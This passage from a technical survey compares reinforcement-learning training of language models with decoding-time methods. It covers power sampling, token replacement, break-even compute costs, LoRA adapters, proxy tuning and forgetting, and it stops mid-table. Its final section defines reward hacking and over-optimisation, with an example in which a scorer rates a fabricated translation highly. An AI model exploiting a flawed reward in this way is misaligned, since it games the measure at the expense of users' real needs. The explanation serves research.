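Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which raised its average accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, the original power sampling algorithm averaged 11.7%, compared with 9.8% for plain sampling, 15.0% for greedy decoding and 23.0% for the trained model. Power sampling clearly fell far short of the trained model, but greedy decoding's lead over it is uncertain because the greedy figure comes from one answer per problem, with nine correct out of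 60. On all 120 problems, a variant of power sampling that regenerated only from selected positions scored 9.8%, no better than plain sampling.

Even on MATH-500, power sampling raised this model's accuracy only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because the baselines differ. Karan and Du's baseline was plain sampling at a temperature of 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which already sharpens the distribution. The baseline cannot fully explain the difference, because Karan and Du's sampler also closed about 70% of the gap between their low-temperature result and GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

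Answer length probably explains some of the rest. In Karan and Du's experiment, GRPO lengthened the average MATH500 answer only from 600 to 671 tokens, but in the AIME experiment, training doubled the average from about 3,250 to 6,500. Nothing in power sampling favours such long answers, and longer texts give it more to revise. When Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling to AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repeated text is very predictable, so a sampler that favours likely text can easily get stuck in it.

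### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of an answer where training makes the difference. Their method runs the base model and the trained model on the same text. If both have the same most likely next token, the system samples from the base model. If their most likely tokens differ, it uses the trained model's. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the base model generated the rest of the tokens.

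Accuracy on the 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. A few changed tokens can have such a large effect because the base model continues from each one. The combined answers were almost as long as the trained model's.

The trained model began its answers with "Alright". Just forcing the base model to start with that word raised accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The later choices contributed more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a rule inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, the base model's accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the successful answers to problems the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

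In another test of the sharpening claim, Zhang and colleagues kept the same "Alright" opening but used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy reached only 14.7%, much lower than when they used the trained model's tokens at those positions. Training had changed which token was most probable in some places, as well as making some of the base model's top tokens more probable, although the new top tokens may already have had a fair probability in the base model.

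The combination also kept more variety than the trained model. The table shows pass@k from a separate, larger run.

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Token replacement | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained model at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Token replacement solved significantly more problems than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Taking 92% of answers entirely from the trained model and the rest entirely from the base model gave only 61.5%, so mixing the two models within each answer mattered.

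Token replacement still requires training, because it runs the trained model alongside the base model at every step. However, it shows that most of the benefit of training depends on relatively few token choices.

### When matching training would take a million samples

A base model may need tens or hundreds of samples to match a trained one in mathematics, and can need many more for drawing. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs that draw a described scene. The reward was the similarity between the description and the finished image, as measured by a vision model. On a test of details such as colours, positions and numbers of objects, the model's score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

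They also compared later versions of the model with an early checkpoint, using best-of-N with the similarity score. The gap narrowed as N grew, and extending the trend suggested that the early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match them. That is far beyond any practical test, and the score was also the training reward, so some of the gap may reflect skill at getting high scores from the vision model. However, the early checkpoint had already received 30 steps of reinforcement learning, so the original model might need even more samples.

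Such numbers are plausible when many things have to go right in one output. The model built a motorcycle from eight parts late in training, compared with four at the early checkpoint. If a model drew each of eight parts well one time in five, independently of the others, it would draw all eight well about once in 390,000 drawings. A modest improvement on each part would make good drawings much more common. The same arithmetic applies to a long proof in which every step must be correct.

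### Who checks the answer?

A high pass@k is useful only if something can identify the correct answer. In Zhang and colleagues' larger run, the base model's pass@4 was 20.8%, slightly above the 19.8% the trained model scored with a single answer. With a perfect checker, four samples from the base model would have been enough to match the trained model's single answer on these problems. A programmer who has already written tests has something close to such a checker.

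Someone who asks a new mathematics question usually has no such checker. Power sampling then relies on likelihood, which was not a good enough guide on AIME. Majority voting among 16 answers also needs no checker, and it raised the base model's accuracy on the 120 problems from 10.0% to 16.7%. This was a larger gain than power sampling achieved, but the trained model reached 19.3% with one answer and 25.8% with voting.

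## What does each approach cost, and when does training pay for itself?

Training requires most of its computation in advance, while a decoding-time fix adds computation to every query. Training therefore uses less computation overall only once the model has answered enough queries. In one translation experiment, reinforcement learning took four to seven hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), and it saved that much GPU time after a few thousand sentences. The break-even point can vary enormously with the task and method.

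### What each side pays for

Reinforcement learning needs a set of prompts and a source of rewards. BLEU requires a reference for every prompt, and a reward model requires human comparisons and its own training run. At each step, the developer has to generate outputs, score them and update the weights. Fine-tuning on existing examples skips the generating and scoring, but someone has to write or choose the examples.

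*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates such costs for a 4-billion-parameter model, at a rental price of $1.50 an hour for an Nvidia A100 GPU. It assumes that training uses about 40% of the GPU's peak speed and notes that generating text is usually less efficient. A common approximation is two operations per parameter for each generated token and six for each token used in an update. If generation reaches 10% of peak speed and the model writes eight 1,000-token answers for each training prompt, generating the answers would cost about $0.0009 and updating the weights about $0.0006. Training on one prompt would therefore cost as much as generating the extra answers for two best-of-8 queries.

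A decoding-time fix requires extra outputs or model calls for each query, and often calls to a scorer. The scorer, or a second language model, takes up memory for as long as the system runs. Users also wait for the extra work, whereas training happens before they ask anything.

### The break-even rule

Let T be the cost of training and d the extra cost per query of the decoding-time fix, compared with plain decoding. Training pays for itself once the number of queries exceeds

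T / d

The two costs can be in minutes, dollars or tokens, as long as both use the same unit.

Ramos and colleagues timed their translation systems on one Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU, with COMET as the utility. For English to German on the WMT16 dataset, reinforcement learning took 288 minutes. Translating the 2,999 test sentences took 5 minutes with plain decoding and 212 minutes with MBR decoding, which generated 100 candidates per sentence. The extra 207 minutes come to about 4.1 seconds per sentence, so training followed by plain decoding takes less total time than MBR decoding after about 4,200 sentences.

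| Dataset | Training (minutes) | Test sentences | Plain decoding (minutes) | MBR decoding (minutes) | Break-even (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16, English to German | 288 | 2,999 | 5 | 212 | 4,200 |
| WMT15, English to French | 242 | 1,500 | 3 | 55 | 7,000 |
| IWSLT2017, English to German | 354 | 8,079 | 13 | 500 | 5,900 |
| IWSLT2017, English to French | 403 | 8,597 | 16 | 660 | 5,400 |

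N-best reranking was slightly faster than MBR decoding. It took 183 minutes on WMT16, which moves the break-even point there to about 4,900 sentences. The difference is small even though MBR decoding needs 10,000 comparisons per sentence and reranking needs only 100 scores, so generating candidates probably took most of the time in both methods.

These figures exclude the initial ordinary fine-tuning, which took 480 minutes on WMT16, longer than reinforcement learning. Both approaches start from the fine-tuned model, so this step adds the same time to each.

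### What the calculation leaves out

The 288 minutes cover one successful run. To find good settings for this language pair, Ramos and colleagues trained 18 models with reinforcement learning, using three rewards and six combinations of training data. If a developer needed all 18 runs and each took 288 minutes, the break-even point would rise to about 75,000 sentences. Ramos and colleagues also tried different decoding settings, which requires no training.

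The calculation also treats the two approaches as equally good. MBR decoding raised COMET about twice as much as training did on this dataset, so a fairer comparison would use fewer candidates. If 20 candidates were enough to match the trained model, decoding would take about a fifth as much compute, and training would break even after about 21,000 sentences. In other cases, decoding has not matched training with any amount of compute tried so far. Mittal and colleagues found that power sampling was less accurate than plain sampling on hard mathematics problems.

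When the utility changes or a developer replaces the underlying model, the developer has to train again, and the new training run has to pay for itself before the next change.

Finally, a trained model can use more compute per query than the original. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on AIME problems, training doubled the average length of an answer. If e is the extra compute for each answer from the trained model, the break-even point becomes T / (d − e). Compared with best-of-4, which generates three extra answers per query, a trained model whose answers are twice as long saves the equivalent of two original answers instead of three, so it needs 50% more queries to break even. If its answers were four times as long, it would use as many tokens as best-of-4 and never break even.

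### What moves the break-even point

The extra compute that best-of-N uses per query grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of samples, so doubling N halves the number of queries after which training saves compute overall. For the drawing programs that Chen and colleagues studied, best-of-N would need about a million candidates per query to match 1,000 steps of training. Even if every training step used 1,000 drawings, the whole run would generate no more drawings than a single best-of-N query, so training would save compute almost immediately.

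A larger model needs more compute for both training and generation. If both increase in the same proportion, the break-even point doesn't change. It can change if the scorer stays small while the language model grows, or if training no longer fits on the available hardware.

The WMT16 system would break even after 12 weeks at 50 sentences a day, or after 70 minutes at one sentence per second. A developer who expects to replace the model within a month should count only the queries it will receive before then.

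**The share of queries that need correction.** If only a share h of queries need the decoding-time fix and identifying them costs c per query, the break-even point is

T / (c + h × d)

If a quarter of the WMT16 sentences needed correction and the system could identify them with negligible computation, training would break even after about 17,000 sentences instead of 4,200.

### The cost of recent training runs

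Chang and colleagues trained chatbots with BLEU as the reward and used 1,357 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips for all their training experiments, including exploratory ones. The paper describes more than 30 trained models, so the average was about 40 hours or less per model.

BLEU scores responses up to 48 times faster than the reward model, but this saves little time over a whole training run. Scoring the 40,000 responses in a main run one at a time would take about 26 minutes with the reward model and about half a minute with BLEU, or about three minutes with the slower version of BLEU used in the experiments. BLEU saves more by removing the need to train a reward model and collect human preferences for it.

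BLEU needs references instead, which can be cheap. Chang and colleagues paid about $352 for three commercial models to answer their pool of 50,000 prompts, and a fourth was free at the time. They estimated that each model would take 10 to 45 hours.

Distillation can reduce the cost of training. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets feedback on every token. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and gave better results. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, that is about $27,000 against $2,700.

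The lower figure doesn't include the cost of creating the teacher, so distillation is cheap mainly for developers who already have a teacher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that distillation improved students quickly and then levelled off, or even made them worse when the teacher came from a different model family, while reinforcement learning improved them more slowly but for longer. Distillation worked about as well with one sampled answer per prompt as with eight, which lowers its cost further.

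Generating less text during training also saves time. *RPO* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the model continues from saved reasoning and writes only the last part of each answer. Its training time was as little as 7.4% of GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A reduction to 21.1% in the WMT16 example would lower the break-even point to about 900 sentences.

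Fine-tuning a model on the outputs of a compute-intensive decoder takes much longer to recover the compute it uses. Finkelstein and colleagues used MBR decoding to translate 200,000 sentences and then trained on the results. Even if the training itself took no compute, the new model would have to translate more than 200,000 sentences before it saved as much compute as MBR decoding used to produce its training data.

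### Delay and computation in power sampling

Power sampling rewrites parts of an answer repeatedly to make it more likely under the model. Karan and Du estimate how many tokens it generates, relative to ordinary sampling, as

M × L / (4B)

where M is the number of rewrites per block, L the length of the answer and B the length of a block. With their settings of M = 10, L = 679 and B = 192, this gives 8.84.

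Running power sampling once over a dataset generates about as much text as one pass of GRPO with eight samples per problem. But GRPO typically uses 16, and the training set in this comparison contained 7,500 problems, so one pass would generate 120,000 answers. Power sampling adds the equivalent of about eight answers per query, so it would reach that total after about 15,000 queries. This break-even point would be higher if it also counted the weight updates or further passes through the data.

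The ratio grows with the length of the answer, so the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the length. The base model's answers in Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment averaged about 3,250 tokens. At that length, the method with the same settings would generate about 42 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Reducing the rewrites from ten to two per block would cut the tokens generated by 80%, and in Karan and Du's tests it lowered accuracy by no more than three or four percentage points.

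Power sampling increases response time by more than it increases the number of tokens generated. Besides the 28-fold slowdown on Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues measured an 18-fold slowdown on the mathematics version of that model. They also proved that with ten rewrites per block, the method requires at least six times as much computation as ordinary sampling, even if each rewrite changes only the latest block.

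Their faster method, Power-SMC, still runs the model for each of its N candidates at every token. It added only 46% to the running time on the mathematics model because the GPU processes the candidates together. On a GPU with spare capacity, the extra candidates add almost nothing to the cost. On a busy server, they use capacity that could have served other queries, so the cost per query can be many times higher even though the delay is small. A developer who put only the delay into the break-even rule would underestimate d and might keep using Power-SMC long after training had become cheaper.

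*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) evaluates eight possible continuations at a time, generating eight short previews of what might follow each one, instead of rewriting finished text. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, in the case where the original method was slowest, this reduced the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 4.1 minutes to 0.36. The speedup was about 11-fold in both cases, so it did not depend much on model size.

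### Spending less on each query

A system can save computation by dropping weak candidate answers before they are complete. Suppose it starts 16 answers, scores them when they are a quarter finished and continues only the four with the highest scores. It generates the equivalent of 16 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 7 complete answers instead of 16. However, it may drop an answer that started poorly but would have become the best one. Power-SMC does not save computation this way because it replaces every candidate it drops.

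A system can also stop sampling as soon as one answer is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) generates candidates in small batches so that it can stop early. In the running example, best-of-4 always samples four translations and has an expected utility of 0.56. A system that stops at the first translation at least as good as B, with a limit of four, needs 2.2 samples on average and has an expected utility of 0.53. This saves almost half the samples and loses little utility, provided the scorer is accurate. The paper tested the method on film reviews with a very small model (270 million parameters), so the results are weak evidence about the savings on larger models.

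The system can also check a single answer and correct it only if it fails. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that this took the least computation of several ways to make models follow instructions more reliably. Generating several rewrites and choosing the best worked better but took more computation. Sampling several answers from scratch took slightly less computation than sampling rewrites but did not work as well, probably because revising a draft is easier than writing a new answer. If a check takes a tenth as much computation as an answer and a fifth of answers need one rewrite, the average extra computation per query equals 0.3 answers. Best-of-4 adds three answers per query, ten times as much, so a trained model would have to handle ten times as many queries to make up for the computation used in training if it replaced this method instead of best-of-4.

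Extra rounds of revision can make results worse. In an experiment in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), the success rate was 60.3% without revision, 68.1% after two rounds, 67.3% after three and 68.8% after four. The third round corrected 10.1% of the wrong answers and made 5.8% of the correct ones wrong, which lowered the success rate because there were about twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. Stopping after two rounds used 63% of the computation of four rounds and achieved almost the same success rate.

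The paper's method learns how much computation to give each query, and it uses fewer tokens overall than a fixed rule only after enough queries. Learning how many candidates to generate took about 30 million tokens and saved 2,150 tokens per query compared with the best fixed number, so it broke even after about 14,000 queries. Learning when to revise took about 10 million tokens and saved 500 per query compared with always revising twice, so it broke even after about 20,000 queries.

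## Which approach is feasible for very large general-purpose models?

In 2022, Josifoski and colleagues relied on prompting for MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, because each call took so much computation that value-guided beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were impractical. They also expected fine-tuning to be impossible in many cases. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on models several times as large, and calls to large models now need less computation. The remaining obstacles are that many users do not have the weights and that side effects could harm a general-purpose model's many other abilities.

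### Search is cheaper than it was

Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model that has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token, whereas MT-NLG used all 530 billion of its parameters. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so Kimi K2 needs about a seventeenth as much as MT-NLG.

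Its successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Value-guided beam search with five beams on this model would therefore take about as much language-model computation as greedy decoding on MT-NLG, plus the calls to the value model.

Developers are also now used to answers that take more computation. If MT-NLG wrote 30 tokens about a sports question, tree search with 50 simulations per token would make 1,500 calls. The trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote about 6,500 tokens for an average AIME problem without any search. Tree search over an answer of that length would make about 325,000 calls. The 2022 objection therefore still applies to tree search over long answers, but it is weak for short ones. It was never as strong against best-of-N, which can generate its candidates in parallel.

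### Reinforcement learning with a trillion parameters

DeepSeek has published the cost of training its reasoning model R1, which is described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. At that price, the extra training took about 147,000 hours, or about 6% of the pretraining time. Spread over 10 million queries, $294,000 is about three cents per query.

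Developers have since used reinforcement learning on larger models. Kimi K2's training included a reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacted with real and simulated environments. Moonshot AI then trained *Kimi K2.5* (2026) on text and images together. For Kimi K3, it used reinforcement learning on general tasks, programming and multi-step work with tools, at several levels of reasoning effort.

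*Every Step Evolves* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the difficulties. It describes how the Ling Team at Inclusion AI trained Ring-1T, a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses about 50 billion per token. The team first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on human preferences. In the second stage, each update used 480 problems with eight answers each, and an answer could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

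The system generated answers with one program and updated the weights with another, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The policy gradient is derived for samples from the model being updated, so this mismatch introduces errors. Mixtures of experts make the mismatch worse because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts. The team proved that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a fixed factor at every step. At 1% per step, it would be about 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.

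Their remedy, IcePop, computes the ratio

k = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

for every token. If k lies between 0.5 and 5, the method multiplies the token's update by k. Otherwise it discards the update. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the training program gives it 0.24, k is 0.8 and the token counts slightly less. If the training program gives it 0.10, k is 0.33 and the token has no effect.

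A few long answers could also hold up the whole system, so the team limited the number of tokens per round. When the finished answers reached this limit, the system updated the model, saved the unfinished answers and continued them with the new version.

Smaller companies can also run this kind of training, though not on the very largest models. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning on a model with 106 billion parameters, using up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. They released the weights and the training software. For larger models, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports reducing the memory needed on each chip for DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, from 199.5 gigabytes to under 80. Its tests still used 1,024 H100 chips, or 256 of a newer type. A developer who has the weights may be able to afford the training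 but still lack a large enough cluster or the engineers to run it.

### Low-rank adapters

Much of that hardware is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning stores extra numbers for every weight, including its gradient and running averages of past gradients. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that this usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model does. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. It replaces each weight matrix W with

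W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant. If W has N rows and N columns, B has N rows and r columns, and A has r rows and N columns. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter. The number r is the adapter's rank. With N = 8,192 and r = 16, W contains about 67 million numbers and the adapter about 262,000, or 0.4% as many.

Training an adapter needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, and each step takes about a third less computation than ordinary training. Ordinary training computes each layer's output, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights, and these three take about the same amount of computation. With an adapter, the weight gradient takes very little.

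Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying many learning rates for each. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset contained more information than they could store. Large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, whatever the adapters' rank. Adapters also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which hold a minority of the weights.

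For reinforcement learning, even a rank of 1 was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training provides. A model can learn something from every token of an example answer, but policy-gradient training gives it only one score per answer, which provides roughly one bit if answers are marked right or wrong. One of their mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters.

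By the same count, a low-rank adapter could hold the reward information from the 5.3 million answers used to train R1-Zero, an early version of R1. This is a prediction, since the reinforcement learning experiments used models of only 8 billion parameters. But the argument doesn't depend on the model being small, because a larger model has a larger adapter at the same rank, while the number of bits in the rewards stays the same. The argument is weaker for methods that score individual tokens, such as the translation training used for TranslateGemma, because they provide more information per answer.

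A high rank is not always a safe choice. *Structure Over Scale* reports that with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, raising the rank beyond a threshold made training collapse irrecoverably. Thinking Machines saw almost identical progress at different ranks, so the danger probably depends on other settings. Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer*, part of the documentation for its fine-tuning service, warns that adapters need a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning and that people often forget to change it.

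Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so two models that score equally well on the target task could still differ elsewhere.

### Guiding a large model with small ones

Developers can also train a small model and transfer the effect to a large one during decoding. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models on the same text: the large model, a small tuned model, and the small model as it was before tuning. For every possible next token, they compute

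large model's logit + α × (small tuned model's logit − small untuned model's logit)

and turn the results into probabilities. The main experiments set α to 1. This is equivalent to multiplying each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small models' probabilities, then rescaling.

Suppose a user asks a school mathematics question. The large model gives a probability of 0.5 to starting with a bare number and 0.1 to starting with an explanation. In the small model, tuning has lowered the probability of the bare number from 0.4 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.25, and raised that of the explanation from 0.1 to 0.5, a ratio of 5. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.125 and 0.5, so the explanation becomes four times as likely as the bare number.

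Liu, Han and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 to guide the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. The table shows percentages, where lower is better for toxicity and higher is better for the rest.

| Benchmark | 70B, untuned | 70B, guided | 70B, directly tuned | 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open instructions) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
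| GSM (school mathematics) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

On average, guidance closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned large model. This overstates the method's benefit, because the small tuned model alone would close about 76% by the same calculation. Most of the gap came from the untuned model's failure to follow instructions, which a small model can fix. In mathematics, where model size matters more, guidance closed only about half of the gap.

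Training the small model on one task gave better results. After Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, the guided 70-billion-parameter model answered 62.7% correctly, compared with 63.1% after direct fine-tuning and 55.8% for the small model alone. The method worked less well for programming. Guided by a small model specialised in Python, the large model solved 70.7% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the small model alone and 89.2% for a directly tuned large model. On a set of harder Python problems, the guided model did worse than the small one.

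Other researchers developed emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same equation, at about the same time. According to Liu, Han and colleagues, its developers used it mainly to separate the effects of larger-scale pretraining from those of instruction tuning. As in Decoding-time Realignment, the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities stands in for the reward, so the equation approximates the effect of training the large model with reinforcement learning on that reward and a KL penalty.

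GenARM, a related method, replaces the pair of small models with one. It trains a small reward model that scores a response by summing one log-probability per token, so a single call scores every possible next token. The decoder then raises the reward model's probabilities to a power that sets the strength of the guidance, and multiplies the large model's probabilities by the result.

Decoding with the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long when the three models ran in turn. A larger main model reduces the relative overhead only if it also uses more computation per token. Two 7-billion-parameter models add about 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. They add about 44% for Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, and about 13% for Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion.

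The models normally have to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for single bytes instead of tokens. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to guide an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The guided model consistently did better than both the unguided Llama model and the small tuned model.

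### What each kind of access allows

| Access to the large model | Possible training | Possible decoding-time fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All methods, given enough hardware | All methods |
| A hosted fine-tuning service | Whatever the service supports, often adapters | Depends on what the service returns |
| Text and token scores | None, but the user can train a small guide | Guidance by small models, if the scores cover enough tokens |
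| Text only | None | Prompting, best-of-N, MBR decoding, voting and revision |

Companies have released the weights of Ring-1T and Kimi K3, so anyone may change them, but using them takes a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 35 chips that each have 80 gigabytes of memory.

A hosted service removes that problem, because the provider holds the weights and the customer supplies examples or rewards. Adapters suit this arrangement because one copy of the base model can serve many customers at once, each with its own adapter.

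Partial access to token scores allows much less than full access. Liu, Han and colleagues tried their method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written response. This limited them to multiple-choice questions, where they had to adjust the scores of only the four answer letters. The questions were about news from after GPT-3.5's training, and guidance from a 7-billion-parameter model with newer information raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This small gain came under favourable conditions, because they had trained the smaller model on articles retrieved for those questions.

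A user who sees only a model's text output can go beyond prompting by using best-of-N or MBR decoding. These methods need finished outputs and a scorer or similarity metric, which can run on the user's own computer. The user can't use power sampling, ARGS or value-guided beam search, because they need the model's probabilities.

### Improving one task without damaging others

A general-purpose model has to keep abilities, such as programming, that a translation system could lose without harm. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that each round of further training can undo some of what earlier rounds achieved. It cites experiments in which instruction tuning worsened models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

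Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage to a model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

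The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation among the language models. Developers can measure it during training without testing every other ability.

Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model than fine-tuning does because it trains on the model's own outputs. If the model gives one correct program a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.01, the nearest distribution that always returns a correct program keeps their 20 to 1 ratio and has a divergence of log(1 / 0.21), or about 1.56. Fine-tuning on examples that always contain the rarer program pushes the divergence toward log 100, or about 4.61, for the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to move that far because it rarely samples the rarer program.

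Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small image classifier, for which they could calculate the nearest fully accurate distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on labels from that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends on the distribution the model learns, and developers can fine-tune safely if they choose examples close to what the model already produces.

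Fine-tuning on examples can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier with several acceptable wordings for each answer. Fine-tuning teaches the classifier both the answer and the wording of the examples, and fitting the wording can shift the boundary it had already learned between answers. Training with a reward that accepts every correct wording avoids this problem.

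Divergence may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined groups of attention heads that work together in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning on science questions disrupted these groups more than reinforcement learning did, but it also taught the model the new task faster. Developers may therefore have to train longer to get better retention. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026), Rottman, Tonin and colleagues derive a limit on divergence that depends on an adapter's rank, though only for a single-layer model. If something similar holds for full models, a low-rank adapter may offer some protection by itself.

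These experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3 or Ring-1T, and it is unclear how forgetting changes with model size. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites results in which forgetting got worse between 1 and 7 billion parameters, while Shenfeld and colleagues cite work in which larger models were more robust to forgetting.

Developers of large models combine reinforcement learning with further measures to protect the models' other abilities. The Ling Team set the KL penalty to zero but added the final stage on general tasks partly to preserve Ring-1T's reasoning while improving its writing, safety and ability to follow instructions. For the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists and then distilled them into one model, according to the company VESSL AI. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler precaution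 for fine-tuning, which is to mix in some of the model's original training data and some responses from the unmodified model. The original data were available because Nvidia had published them, but many other models' data are private.

### Users who want different things

A single set of weights has to suit all users, who may disagree about what a good output is. Decoding-time fixes can accommodate them by changing the scorer or the guidance strength for each request. When Liu, Han and colleagues increased the guidance strength, α, from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, the guided model's answers kept becoming more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline more questions. A medical service and a brainstorming tool could use the same three models with different values of α.

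Leaving the weights unchanged may also preserve the model's knowledge. On the open-ended questions in TruthfulQA, 92.3% of the guided 70-billion-parameter model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned version, whose answers were only slightly more informative. This comparison covers one benchmark and one family of models, but any harm from guidance ends when the provider turns it off.

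Adapters share that advantage, because removing one restores the original model. They are also small enough to store one for each customer. At two bytes per parameter, a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 6 megabytes, so 10,000 of them would take 60 gigabytes. But each adapter needs its own training run and enough examples or rewards from that customer. A customer who sends only a few dozen queries will rarely provide enough of either, and the training would probably cost more than it was worth. Best-of-N needs only a scorer that reflects what the customer wants.

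## What happens when the measure of utility is wrong?

A scorer can only estimate what users want. When a system optimises heavily for an imperfect score, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs levels off and may then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when a model has learned to exploit a particular flaw in its reward. Over-optimisation can happen during both training and decoding.

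Suppose the model in the running example can also produce translation D, which reads well but invents a detail. D has a probability of 0.01, which lowers C's to 0.09. D's true utility is zero, but the scorer gives it 0.95. The scorer rates A, B and C correctly. The table shows what best-of-N returns on average.

| Samples (N) | Score | True utility |
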